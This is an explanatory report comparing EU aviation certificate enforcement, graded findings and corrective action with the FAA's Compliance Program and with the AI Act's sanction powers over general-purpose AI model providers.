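# Graded aviation enforcement and AI Act sanctions for general-purpose AI providers

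## Certified airlines and unlicensed AI models

European Union safety law applies to both airlines and developers of large AI models, and public authorities can act against companies that break the rules. An airline needs a certificate before it may carry paying passengers, and the authority that issued the certificate can limit, suspend or revoke it. A company needs no certificate to release a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these companies under the 2024 AI Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026.

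### The air operator certificate

An airline operates under an air operator certificate (AOC). Under Article 30 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the EU's general law on civil aviation, an authority issues the certificate once the applicant has shown that it complies with the operating rules. The certificate lists what the airline may do (its "privileges"), and the authority can later add to or shorten the list. It can also limit, suspend or revoke the certificate when the holder no longer complies.

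The competent authority holds these powers. It is usually the national aviation authority of the member state where the airline has its principal place of business. A member state can also hand the task to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which then issues the air operator certificate (AOC) on the state's behalf. The AOC covers the company and how it operates, while aircraft designs need separate approval.

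Two EU rules make commercial flight without an air operator certificate (AOC) unlawful. *ORO.AOC.100 Application for an air operator certificate* (2015), part of the EU's air operations rules, requires an operator to obtain an AOC before it starts commercial air transport. *Regulation (EC) No 1008/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) prohibits companies established in the EU from carrying passengers, mail or cargo for payment without an operating licence, except on local flights or in ultralight or unpowered aircraft. The licence is an economic permit, for which a licensing authority examines ownership, finances and insurance, but it also depends at all times on a valid AOC. If the safety authority suspends or withdraws the AOC, the licensing authority must immediately suspend or revoke the licence.

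In a leaflet for prospective operators, EASA (2024) divides the process of getting an air operator certificate (AOC) into five phases: pre-application, formal application, document evaluation, demonstration and inspection, and certification. The company should submit its formal application at least 90 days before it plans to start operations, with up to 19 checklists explaining how it meets the requirements, from fuel planning to crew duty times. Inspectors then read the manuals, may interview the proposed managers, and watch the company at work, including on demonstration flights over the routes it wants to serve. EASA issues the AOC only after the company has corrected every non-compliance and the inspectors have confirmed the corrections.

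Every certified operator must also run a safety management system, a set of documented procedures for finding hazards in its own operation, judging their risks, acting on them and checking whether the action worked. EASA expects companies with more than 20 staff in the operation to describe the system in a safety management manual, including who is responsible for what and how the company investigates incidents and handles organisational change.

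An airline's certificate has no expiry date. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), in its 2019 version, the authority instead audits and inspects the holder, sometimes unannounced, in planning cycles of at most 24 months. It can extend the cycle to 36 months for a company that controls its hazards well and corrects faults on time, and to 48 months for one that also reports continuously on its own safety performance. It can shorten the cycle for a company that performs poorly. Inspectors record each breach as a finding, which the authority grades by how much it endangers flight.

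An airline needs the authority's approval before it makes some changes, including any change to the scope of its certificate. If it goes ahead without approval, the authority must suspend, limit or revoke the certificate. The airline must also have an accountable manager, a named person with the authority to ensure that the company can pay for its activities and carry them out within the rules. Not having one is among the most serious breaches on the authority's scale.

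### GPAI providers and their duties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models fall on the provider. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act after the July 2026 changes, contains the definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The same rules apply wherever the provider is located, so they cover American and Chinese developers too. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model is a downstream provider, and the model's provider must give it information.

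A model counts as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how it reaches the market. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

Extra duties apply to a GPAI model with systemic risk. Under the Act, this risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services that depend on the model. The Commission's examples, reported by The Brussels Times, include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control,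 cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Act also sets a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

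Article 53 sets out the duties of all GPAI providers. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents systemic risk, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

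Article 54 requires providers established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative keeps the paperwork and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Most of these duties are open-ended. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

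To help providers meet these duties, the EU published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

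### Notice without permission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the systemic-risk level, or after it becomes known that the model will reach it. A developer planning a training run well above 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model is finished, and the Commission may learn of a model months before the public does.

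The provider sends the Commission a notice, though, not an application. The notice must include the information that shows the model meets the condition, and the provider may add arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds these arguments unconvincing, it rejects them, and the model keeps its classification and the duties that go with it. Articles 51 to 56 do not require the provider to wait for an answer before releasing the model. A provider from outside the EU must appoint its representative before placing the model on the market, but this only gives it an address in the EU, and no official has to examine the model first.

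The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to undergo a conformity assessment, an advance check that they meet the Act's requirements. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Act has no equivalent step for the models on which these systems are built.

Inspectors watch an airline operate on demonstration flights before it carries its first passenger. A model provider does its own evaluation and risk assessment, and officials may see the results only after the model is on sale. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity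 to check such claims, for instance on computing power and evaluation results. The groups campaign for strict enforcement, but their description fits Article 52, under which the provider must first report that its own model has reached the threshold for those obligations.

The Code of Practice narrows the gap somewhat. Under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, a provider must define and allocate four responsibilities internally: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. Management must provide the staff, money, information and computing power needed to carry them out. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, and many would be familiar to an airline's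 safety manager.

The code may also matter to companies that never signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents GPAI providers, so he has seen the correspondence but also has some interest in clients taking it seriously. Even on his reading, the AI rules differ from aviation's, because an applicant without a working safety management system gets no AOC and cannot fly, while a provider with a weak safety framework can sell its model until the Commission notices and acts.

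### Punishing, correcting, stopping

A sanction can punish a past breach, force a correction, or stop a dangerous activity. Lawyers and journalists often call all three "enforcement" without distinguishing them. Suppose an airline's crews have been flying longer hours than the rules allow. A fine for last winter's rosters punishes the airline. An order to rewrite the rosters by the end of the month, backed by a heavier sanction if the airline misses the deadline, forces a correction. A ban on flights until rested crews are available stops the danger, even if nobody pays a fine.

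Punishment comes after a violation, so it protects passengers only to the extent that airlines expected it and behaved accordingly. A correction order leaves the danger in place until the deadline, which is tolerable for a gap in a training file but much less so for a faulty engine. Stopping the activity works immediately, but it halts safe flights along with unsafe ones, and part of the burden falls on passengers with tickets.

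Suspending an air operator certificate (AOC) stops the airline's flights and pushes it to fix the fault quickly, since doing so gets the certificate back. The lost revenue hurts much as a fine would, although the law does not treat suspension as a penalty. Under Article 30 the authority may act when the holder "no longer complies", so on a literal reading it has no ground to suspend over a fault the airline has already fixed. The rule on unapproved changes is closer to punishment, because the authority must act against the certificate once the operator has made a change without approval.

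Under the AI Act, the Commission has separate powers for these purposes. It can punish a provider with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under Article 93, it can request measures that force a correction or, in their strongest form, restrict, withdraw or recall the model to stop the danger. For each of these, the Commission has to build a case while the model stays on sale. By contrast, the law already forbids any company without an AOC to fly, including an airline that has lost its own.

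The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Uuk reports that in November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including how the two companies had changed their security and safety practices in response. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission will need a sanction to threaten them with. Aviation regulators can suspend an airline's certificate, but general-purpose AI models have no certificate to suspend. An equivalent threat would have to make a provider fix a fault it would rather leave alone, and halt a dangerous model that people are already using. The provider would also have to believe that the Commission was able and willing to carry out the threat.

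## How an aviation authority grades a finding and has it corrected

Once an aviation authority has graded a finding, it either sets the airline a deadline to correct the problem or restricts the airline at once. Rule ARO.GEN.350 of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* sets out the steps for airlines and other air operators. ARO stands for "authority requirements for air operations", and the rule requires the regulator to issue the finding and request a correction. In some cases, the regulator must also restrict the airline.

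The UK kept a copy of the EU regulation when it left the EU and has amended it separately since 31 December 2020. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* therefore names the CAA where EU law has "the competent authority". EASA has written a replacement for the EU rule in its *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation*. The UK rule and the EASA draft agree on the tests for each level, the deadlines and the consequences of missing a deadline, so the EU rule now in force very probably contains the same provisions. EASA's list of amending regulations runs to November 2025 and does not include the draft. Hilbert's *Air Operations Regulatory Update* (2025) lists an EASA proposal on general rules scheduled for 2026, which is probably this draft.

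### From a breach to a grade

The procedure starts when the authority learns of a breach, whether through its own oversight, such as an audit, "or by any other means", such as a report from another country. If French inspectors notice that an Irish airline is breaking the rules in France, they must inform the Irish authority and suggest a level for the finding. The breach can concern EU rules, the terms of the certificate or the airline's own manuals. An airline can therefore receive a finding for ignoring its own procedure, even if that procedure is stricter than the law requires.

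The authority must have a system for analysing how much each finding matters for safety, though the rule does not prescribe a method. The authority then assigns the finding one of two levels. Level 1 is for a significant non-compliance that "lowers safety or seriously endangers flight safety" (the UK text has "hazards" instead of "endangers"). Level 2 is for a non-compliance that "could lower safety or endanger flight safety". Taken literally, the levels overlap in the UK wording, because anything that lowers safety could lower it. The draft removes the overlap by limiting level 2 to breaches that the authority has not classified as level 1.

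Four kinds of breach are always level 1:

- The airline denies the authority access to its premises during normal operating hours, after two written requests.
- The airline obtained its certificate, or kept it valid, by submitting falsified documents.
- There is evidence of malpractice or fraudulent use of the certificate.
- The airline has no accountable manager.

An airline could commit any of these with sound aircraft and well-rested crews. They are probably treated so severely because an authority sees very few flights itself. It relies on visits, documents and a manager who answers for the company, and if it cannot trust these, it has little basis for thinking the flights are safe.

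Grading a finding still takes some judgement. The UK CAA's *Airworthiness finding level and safety severity guidance*, written for organisations that maintain and manage aircraft, says that classifying findings can be difficult where the regulation gives no examples. If there is no accountable manager, the CAA may look further into the risks and into how the company is managing until somebody takes over. That is sensible if a manager has died suddenly, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that lists the lack of an accountable manager as a level 1 finding without exceptions.

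The UK CAA's guidance for maintenance companies, *AMC 145.B.50(a) Findings*, gives more concrete examples, which show that a finding's level can depend on how far the fault has spread. A finding is level 1 if control over tool calibration has broken down across a whole product line, so that most of the "calibrated" equipment is suspect. Level 2 findings include a non-compliance that affects a single product, a single use of a component without the tag that shows it is fit for use, and incomplete training documents for the staff who sign off the work.

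Some of the sister rules also provide for "observations", which are inspectors' concerns that fall short of a finding. These rules include the UK CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations* for maintenance companies and its *21.B.225 Findings and corrective actions; observations* for manufacturers. Under the UK CAA's *145.A.95 Findings and observations*, a maintenance company must give each observation due consideration and record what it decided, but it does not have to submit a corrective action plan. ARO.GEN.350 has no such category in either the UK text or the EASA draft. An airline inspector can still mention a concern, but the rule does not require the airline to answer it.

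### Notice, deadline and escalation

Once it makes a finding, the authority must send it to the airline in writing and request corrective action. Where relevant, it also informs the country where the aircraft is registered, which may not be the authority's own.

The authority must respond to a level 1 finding with "immediate and appropriate action to prohibit or limit activities", and if appropriate it must also limit, suspend or revoke the certificate. The restriction lasts until the airline has corrected the fault. Under the UK CAA's *GM1 ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions*, the authority may need to see that the airline has retrained its staff, and audit the training, before the activity resumes.

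After a level 2 finding, the airline keeps flying while it corrects the breach. The authority sets a period for correction that suits the nature of the finding and is initially no longer than three months. According to the UK CAA's *GM2 ARO.GEN.350(d) Findings and corrective actions*, the three months should run from the date of the written notice, not from an inspector's remark at the end of an audit. During this period, the airline proposes a corrective action plan, which the authority accepts if it finds the plan sufficient to deal with the breach.

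The authority may extend the three-month period when it ends, provided it has agreed a satisfactory plan with the airline. The rule sets no upper limit on the extension. This allows time for slower remedies, such as replacing a software system, but an indulgent authority could also leave a level 2 finding uncorrected for much longer than three months.

If the airline fails to submit an acceptable plan, or to carry it out in time, the authority must raise the finding to level 1 and act accordingly, without having to show that the danger has grown. The authority can be lenient only before this point, by accepting a weak plan or extending the deadline. Even a modest breach can therefore lead to a heavier sanction, and the airline knows from the first letter what would trigger it.

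Finally, the authority records the corrective action and the date it closed the finding. This record affects later inspections. Under the EASA draft, an airline that had a level 1 finding or corrected a finding late in the previous 24 months cannot get the longer planning cycles available to well-run airlines.

When a person or business has aviation duties but holds no certificate, the draft requires the authority to take whatever enforcement measures are needed to stop a breach from continuing. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2012/016/R* (2012), which deals with individuals in this position, gives a fine or a ban on the activity as examples and leaves the choice to national law. GPAI providers are in a similar position under the AI Act, which has no graded findings.

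### What a corrective action plan contains

An airline that has found a missing document or replaced a worn part has fixed the immediate problem, but the same thing may happen again. Aviation rules therefore distinguish this kind of fix from corrective action. EASA's guidance for balloon operators, reproduced on the site Balloonwiki, defines corrective action as action that eliminates or mitigates the root cause and prevents the breach from recurring. The corrective action plan should deal with the effects of the breach as well as its cause.

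EASA also offers small operators a model form for internal findings. It has separate boxes for the level of the finding, the root cause, the suggested correction, the corrective action, the person responsible and the time limit. The compliance monitoring manager, who checks that the operator follows the rules, signs at the end to confirm that the correction and the corrective action have worked and that the report can close. This manager should have direct access to the accountable manager, and auditors should not be responsible for the work they audit.

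For an answer to the authority itself, the order matters. A maintenance company must identify the root cause and any contributing factors, then define a plan, and then demonstrate to the authority's satisfaction that it has carried the plan out. Sofema (2023), a firm that trains aviation staff, warns that simply showing that the fault is fixed is not enough. It wants to see the causes, the immediate fix and the steps against recurrence. (Sofema calls the immediate fix the "corrective action", whereas EASA's guidance uses that term for the remedy. An airline that confuses the two may send in half a plan.)

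Finding the root cause usually means asking "why" more than once. In another article, Sofema (2023) discusses an example finding about staff training. One deeper explanation is that the company had too few competent people to manage its training and paperwork, and Sofema suggests asking why again even then. The company accepts the finding and replies that its mechanics "will" complete the missing training. Sofema objects that a corrective action is something a company has already done, and that offering training does not ensure that anybody engages with it.

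### An example: lapsed training records

Suppose an airline has 140 cabin crew who must each repeat emergency training every year. On 2 March an inspector checks 20 training files and finds three without proof of current training. The airline may well have trained these people, and nothing yet suggests a wider problem, so the authority decides that the breach could lower safety and grades it level 2. It sends the written notice on 9 March and gives the airline until 9 June to correct the breach.

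The airline takes the three people off the roster the same day. Two of them had attended a course in January, but the trainer never sent in the attendance sheet. The third missed the course and now takes it. The airline then checks the other 120 files and finds five more gaps, all of them missing paperwork. It completes this immediate fix within two weeks.

The manager responsible for training first explains that a clerk forgot to update the files. When asked why nobody noticed, she finds that one clerk had been copying dates by hand from attendance sheets into the rostering system, and that the company did not reassign the task when he left in December. Reminding staff would therefore not have helped. The airline plans to make two named people responsible for the records and to change the rostering software so that it cannot assign anyone whose training has expired. The authority accepts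 the plan in April.

By late May the airline can send the missing certificates, the results of a test in which the software blocked a crew member with an expired certificate, and an internal audit that found no gaps in 30 files. Inspectors check some files they choose themselves, find them in order and close the finding on 29 May. If the software supplier had needed until August, the airline could have asked for an extension and might have offered to check every roster by hand in the meantime.

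If the airline only sends its crew an e-mail about the importance of training and submits no plan, the authority must raise the finding to level 1 when the period ends on 9 June. It might prohibit the airline from assigning any cabin crew member for whom it cannot prove current training, which could force it to cancel flights in the summer season. The authority now has evidence that the company cannot or will not correct a simple fault in three months, and so may have other faults that the authority has not seen, even though the files are no more dangerous than before the deadline.

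The case could also have started at level 1. If the inspector had found that dozens of crew had flown for months without the training, the authority could reasonably have concluded that the breach was already lowering safety. If the airline had backdated certificates and submitted them to keep its AOC, the falsification would have been a level 1 finding even if the crew were well trained.

### Findings that come back

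An airline can satisfy an inspector with a corrective plan and later fall out of compliance again. According to Sofema's *145.A.95 — Findings*, the most common gap in maintenance companies' responses is corrective action that treats only the symptom, which leads to repeat findings on the same topic. It adds that some companies submit plans consisting only of retraining or reminders. Sofema sells training to these companies, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but here it warns against relying on training alone.

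Sofema's *EASA Compliance Audit* (2026) suggests that when a closed finding recurs, the auditor should ask for samples taken after closure, the root-cause analyses of both the original breach and its recurrence, and any requests managers made for money or staff to solve the problem. These requests are useful evidence because a fault may recur when somebody higher up refused to pay for the remedy. In Sofema's model wording, the repeat leads to a level 2 finding against the company's management system, and that finding can rise to level 1.

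The rules partly address the criticism. They require a root cause and proof, and EASA's guidance makes the operator responsible for following up every corrective action. The EASA draft would also state that the authority's system for managing findings is meant to prevent recurrence as well as restore compliance. The UK text states neither purpose. But ARO.GEN.350 does not require inspectors to return after closure to check whether the remedy lasted. The next audit may check this, and it can be up to two years away, or longer for an airline with a clean record. A company that is good at closing findings on paper could therefore get fewer inspections.

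Counts of findings by level, and of recurring findings, would help show how often this happens. Authorities have to record their findings, but ARO.GEN.350 does not oblige them to publish the totals. The published figures that look most similar are in EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026), but they count findings from ramp inspections, in which officials check a visiting aircraft and its crew on the ground. Inspectors from 48 states carried out 10,683 of these in 2025, on aircraft from 1,229 operators, and recorded 9,844 findings, or 0.92 per inspection. They put 4,754 in category 1, 3,048 in category 2 and 2,042 in category 3.

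These categories are numbered in the opposite direction from the levels, with category 1 minor and category 3 the most serious. About a fifth of the findings were therefore in the most serious category. The findings describe the state of an aircraft on one day, so they give little indication of how many airlines received level 1 findings against their organisation or how quickly airlines corrected level 2 findings.

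### The FAA's Compliance Program

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also prefers correction to punishment, but it sorts breaches differently. In June 2015 it announced a new enforcement policy, now called the Compliance Program. Inspectors can deal with a violation through a "compliance action", such as counselling, extra training or a change in the company's procedures, and the airline pays no penalty. *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the programme and what was known about its results.

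The main condition for a compliance action is that the airline is willing and able to comply. Legal enforcement, which includes civil penalties and the suspension or revocation of certificates, is compulsory if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created or threatened an unacceptable risk to safety, or if a law requires it. It is also compulsory if the airline fails to complete a corrective action. Inspectors can choose whether to refer repeated violations for legal enforcement.

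The invented airline with the missing training records would probably receive a compliance action if it cooperated. If it then did nothing, its inspector would have to refer the case to the FAA's lawyers. This resembles the European escalation from level 2 to level 1. However, a European authority must restrict the activity at once, whereas an FAA lawyer evaluates the case before any sanction follows.

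The larger difference is how much the airline's attitude matters. The EU rule grades a breach mainly by how dangerous it is, and an honest mistake can be level 1 if it seriously endangers flight. The FAA also considers the danger, but gives much more weight to whether the breach was intentional and whether the airline will cooperate. According to Broderick, in *FAA To Enhance Compliance Program Management, Analysis*, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the department's internal watchdog, criticised the FAA for not considering the outcome of an unintentional mistake when it decides whether enforcement is more appropriate. The FAA rejected the suggestion.

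An honest error can endanger passengers as much as a deliberate one, which is a reason to penalise bad outcomes regardless of intent. But the FAA learns about many errors only because airlines and pilots report them, and they may stop reporting if they expect such penalties. The FAA's *Compliance Program* page says its approach "does not suggest that we are going easy on compliance" and that there will be zero tolerance for intentional or reckless behaviour.

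FAA inspectors did change how they handled violations. Before 2015, an inspector could settle a case informally only if the risk was low and the case met eight criteria, including that the violation was inadvertent and not part of a trend. GAO found that the FAA closed more than 6,000 administrative actions, such as warning letters and letters of correction, in fiscal year 2012 and fewer than 2,000 in 2019, with the sharpest fall between 2015 and 2016. Legal enforcement actions declined only slightly. Compliance actions increased over the same period in the three offices whose records GAO examined.

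So the programme seems mostly to have replaced warning letters, while the heavier sanctions remained in use. The drop in letters does not show that airlines broke fewer rules, because the FAA had told its inspectors to handle violations in another way. The number of letters would have fallen even if safety had stayed the same or become worse.

GAO also interviewed staff in seven FAA field offices. Officials in six said the programme made it easier to get a company's cooperation and attention, and officials in four said it gave them more flexibility to deal with the cause of a violation. AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, reported from the same GAO study that officials and industry associations described companies as more open and said some no longer felt the need to hide things. The officials work with the programme and the companies benefit from it, so their approval is weak evidence that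 it prevents accidents. GAO warned that the views it collected from industry and inspectors' unions cannot be generalised.

### Whether the FAA can tell if it works

The FAA's two goals for the programme were the highest level of safety and compliance, and an open exchange of data. In 2020 GAO found that the agency had not established whether the programme met either goal. Of the eight offices that oversee safety standards, three had started to evaluate its effects, two had not yet started, and three had no plans to, one of them because the FAA had not told it to. Nobody supervised the programme as a whole. A working group had guided its introduction but no longer regularly discussed it. FAA officials generally believed that the programme was achieving its safety goals, and gave examples.

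More than a decade before the programme began, GAO (2004) reported that the FAA could not measure how well its enforcement worked. It recommended an evaluation covering administrative actions and cases closed without action, and identifying repeat violators and repeat types of violation. GAO lists that recommendation as implemented, but by 2020 it was again asking the FAA to measure the effects of a new policy.

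GAO cited a February 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, which found that the FAA had for nearly two years let Southwest Airlines fly many aircraft that did not comply with weight and balance rules. Broderick reports that the inspector general also faulted a plan giving Southwest two years to carry out overdue inspections on some of its Boeing 737s, since the FAA had promised "rapid compliance" under its own programme. The inspector general recommended that the FAA make sure airlines and inspectors do not use safety management systems as a substitute for obeying the rules.

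A European authority would have had to grade such a breach. For a level 1 finding, it would have had to restrict the aircraft immediately. For a level 2 finding, the airline would have had three months to correct the breach. The authority could then in principle have extended that period to two years as well, but only with an agreed plan.

The FAA accepted GAO's three recommendations and has acted on all of them, according to GAO's later notes. By 2021 it had created an Executive Council to oversee the programme, and by 2022 it was again collecting data from all the offices centrally. In May 2025 it gave GAO documents showing it had completed annual assessments over the previous four years. An FAA order now requires these assessments, which must include trends in non-compliance. One measure is whether companies correct the violations the FAA finds.

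GAO concluded that the FAA can now better understand the programme's effect on safety, which is a judgement about the FAA's ability to measure that effect. The FAA reported the results of its assessments internally, and GAO's notes include no figures for accidents, repeat violations or the share of corrective actions that lasted.

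## Limiting, suspending and revoking an operator's certificate

A European authority that issues a level 1 finding must restrict the activity at once, before it knows whether the airline can correct the fault. It must also decide whether to act against the certificate. Under the version of ARO.GEN.350 that the UK CAA publishes, the authority can limit, suspend or revoke the certificate "in whole or in part, depending upon the extent of the level 1 finding". The rule sets no maximum duration.

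A limitation restricts what an airline may do under its certificate. A suspension makes the certificate invalid until the airline corrects the fault. Revocation ends the certificate, so an airline that wants to fly again must apply for a new one. The authority does not have to try these measures in order of severity. An airline that forged its training records could lose its certificate outright, while one with a single badly repaired aircraft might lose only the use of that aircraft.

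### How narrow a limitation can be

An AOC has operations specifications attached, which list, for each aircraft type, where the airline may fly and which special permissions it has. These permissions, called specific approvals, cover activities such as landing in very low visibility or carrying dangerous goods. The authority can remove one entry and leave the others in force.

Suppose an airline flies 20 jets and six turboprops, and an audit shows that the contractor that maintains the turboprops has signed for inspections it never carried out. The authority can ground the six turboprops until another company has inspected them, while the jets keep flying. If the contractor had worked on only two aircraft, the authority could ground just those two. If the fault lay in how pilots train for landing in fog, the authority could withdraw the airline's low-visibility approval, and the airline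 would keep flying but divert to other airports when visibility was poor.

Authorities do impose limits on just a few aircraft. Mexico's Federal Civil Aviation Agency once barred the airline Aeromar from flying three ATR 72-600 turboprops, according to *Mexico AFAC temporarily suspends Magnicharters AOC* (2026), a report by the aviation news and analysis firm CAPA. The agency did so because Aeromar had not paid a debt to the Canadian company that leased out the aircraft. Aeromar closed for lack of money in February 2023.

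An authority can also limit an airline's growth. If EASA suspects that a non-EU airline's safety has dropped below international standards, it can temporarily restrict the airline to its current fleet and its current range of flights to Europe while EASA investigates. An authority can set limits even without a breach. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012*, when an airline asks for approval of a major change, the authority sets the conditions under which the airline may fly in the meantime.

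A narrow limitation only works if the authority knows how far the fault extends. With the turboprops, inspectors can trace which aircraft the contractor handled. If the airline's own managers had told the contractor to sign without looking, inspectors would have no reason to trust the jets' records either, and grounding six aircraft would not be enough. This is probably why the rule ties the size of the measure to the extent of the finding.

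### Losing the certificate and getting it back

On the day a suspension of the whole AOC takes effect, the airline stops earning income from flying but still has to pay its staff and aircraft leases. It also loses its operating licence with the AOC, so it has to recover both.

Two small European airlines lost their certificates in early 2026. In February, Austria's aviation authority announced that Mali Air, which had flown private charters from Graz since the 1990s, had no active certificate as of the 16th. *Lisansı iptal edildi uçuşları durdu*, in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reported that the company could therefore neither fly nor sell tickets. In April, *Bir havayolu daha lisansını kaybetti*, in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reported that LEAF, a Maltese charter airline founded the year before, had also lost its certificate, stopped flying and cancelled its planned flights.

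Both newspapers describe these losses as part of a financial crisis among airlines, and Dünya cites experts who say lack of money is the most common reason for losing an AOC. Lack of money can also affect safety, because an airline that cannot pay its bills may put off maintenance or training. An authority that waits for evidence of postponed repairs may act too late.

On 14 April 2026, Mexico's government confirmed that it had suspended the AOC of the airline Magnicharters, which had itself chosen to stop flying three days earlier for a planned two weeks. According to CAPA, the transport ministry said that the airline's lack of financial capacity posed a risk to operational safety. The ministry gave Magnicharters time to submit a plan and said that it would permanently revoke both the certificate and the airline's concession if the airline could not show that it was solvent. Because Magnicharters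 had already stopped flying, the main effect of the suspension was that the airline could no longer decide for itself when to resume.

The Russian regional airline Izhavia lost its air operator's certificate (AOC) after a temporary restriction. CAPA's *Russia FAVT annuls Izhavia's AOC* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 the head of Russia's Federal Air Transport Agency signed an order restricting the AOC until 28 July. The agency demanded changes to Izhavia's flight safety management, its organisation and its internal audits of airworthiness and maintenance. Izhavia's director general called the breaches procedural and organisational, and said the company had drawn up a plan and a schedule. The agency annulled the certificate from 1 August.

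CAPA gives no reason for the annulment, so it is not clear whether Izhavia failed to carry out its plan or the agency found something worse. Russia applies its own rules, but the order of events matches what a European airline can expect if it does not correct a level 1 finding: a restriction, a chance to correct the fault, and then loss of the certificate.

Under the European rule, a suspension has no fixed end date. To recover its certificate, an airline has to convince the authority that suspended it that the problem has been corrected. The case stays on file even then, because authorities must record the enforcement measures they have taken and keep the records for at least five years, unless the rules set another period.

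### Appeals and emergency orders

An airline can appeal against a decision on its certificate, and its main concern is whether it may fly until the appeal is decided.

In the EU, national law governs appeals against a national authority. *CAA procedures in case no compliance*, an ICAO slide deck for Italian flight schools, describes two routes for a school: an appeal to a regional administrative court within 60 days of receiving the decision, or an extraordinary appeal to the head of state within 120 days. These are general remedies in Italian administrative law, so airlines can very probably use them too. Filing an appeal does not by itself stop the measure, so the airline has to ask the court for an interim order. Appeals against EASA decisions go to a board of appeal within the agency, and the decisions remain in force during the appeal unless EASA suspends them.

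Under US law, by contrast, an airline can normally keep flying while it appeals. If the FAA orders a certificate suspended or revoked, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, and the appeal puts the order on hold.

The exception is an emergency order. If the FAA tells the NTSB that an emergency exists and safety requires immediate action, the order takes effect at once, despite any appeal. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order goes back on hold. The NTSB must decide the appeal within 60 days.

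If an appeal puts the sanction on hold, passengers may fly for months with an unsafe airline, but if it does not, an airline may go bankrupt before it wins its case. The American deadlines make such a bankruptcy less likely, though a small airline with one or two aircraft might not survive even 60 days without income.

### Airlines certified outside the EU

EASA cannot suspend an AOC issued by Pakistan or Brazil, but it can keep the holder out of Europe. Under the EU's rules on "third-country operators", last amended by *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/659* (2023), a non-EU airline needs an authorisation from EASA before it may operate commercial flights into, within or out of the EU. It must comply with the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and can no longer make up for a breach with other safety measures. It must also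 report to EASA any accident involving its aircraft, even aircraft that never fly to Europe.

EASA has 30 days to complete its initial assessment after receiving all the documents, and longer if it needs to investigate further or carry out an audit. It grants the authorisation for an unlimited period if the airline has closed every finding and there is no evidence of major deficiencies in its home country's oversight. After a refusal or revocation, EASA can wait nine months before starting on a new application.

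An airline may fly without an authorisation for urgent missions in the public interest, such as disaster relief, and to carry patients. It must notify EASA beforehand and apply for an authorisation within 14 days. The exception lasts at most 12 weeks. If EASA has not decided on the application by then, the airline must immediately stop all commercial flights to the EU, according to EASA (2023).

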